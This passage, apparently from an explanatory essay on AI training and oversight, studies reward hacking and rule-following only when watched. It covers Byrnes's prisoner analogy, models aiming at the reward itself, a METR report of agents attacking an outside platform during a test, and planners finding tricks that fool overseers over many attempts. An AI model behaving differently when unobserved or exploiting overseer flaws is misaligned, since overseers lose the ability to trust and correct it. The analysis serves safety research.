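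Rewards also shape what a model does without determining its reasons. If an overseer is always watching, a planner that always follows the rules earns the same reward as one that follows them only when it might be watched. Byrnes thinks training will favour the second kind, because no overseer catches every violation and the ones she misses earn a reward. He compares penalising an AI system for the violations she catches to punishing a prisoner for trying to escape, since the prisoner learns which attempts fail but still wants to leave.

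Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers it plausible that some models will come to aim at the reward itself, or something close to it, because this is a simple goal that leads directly to good scores. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that AI agents that attacked an outside platform during a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they would be scored.

MONA reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model's goals may differ from its reward, so a planner trained one step at a time could still pursue a goal over many steps, even though training had not rewarded it for doing so.

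### Running the same situation again

A client often sees only the result of the plan she chose, but a developer with a good simulator can try every plan a thousand times. The repeated runs remove most of the luck from the results. They also show how the rejected plans would have done, so a planner gains nothing by steering the developer towards an option that is easy to predict. Testing this way also exposes many faked records, because a strategy with a one-in-ten chance of disaster can look safe in one run but will produce about a hundred disasters in a thousand.

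Rare disasters can still go unseen. If each run has a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, a thousand runs have a 90% chance of showing none.

Turtel and colleagues had the model answer each question several times, but each event happened only once, so the same outcome decided the reward for every answer. A surprising outcome therefore misled the model several times. They also had to make only one pass through the questions, because a model trained on the same questions again learned the answers instead of how to forecast.

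A developer who can rerun everything also gives the planner more chances to find flaws in the reward. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 finds a trick that fools the overseer. A human adviser who writes 500 reports in a career has about a 5% chance of finding it. A model that makes a million attempts will find it about a hundred times, and each time the training algorithm will make the model more likely to use the trick again.
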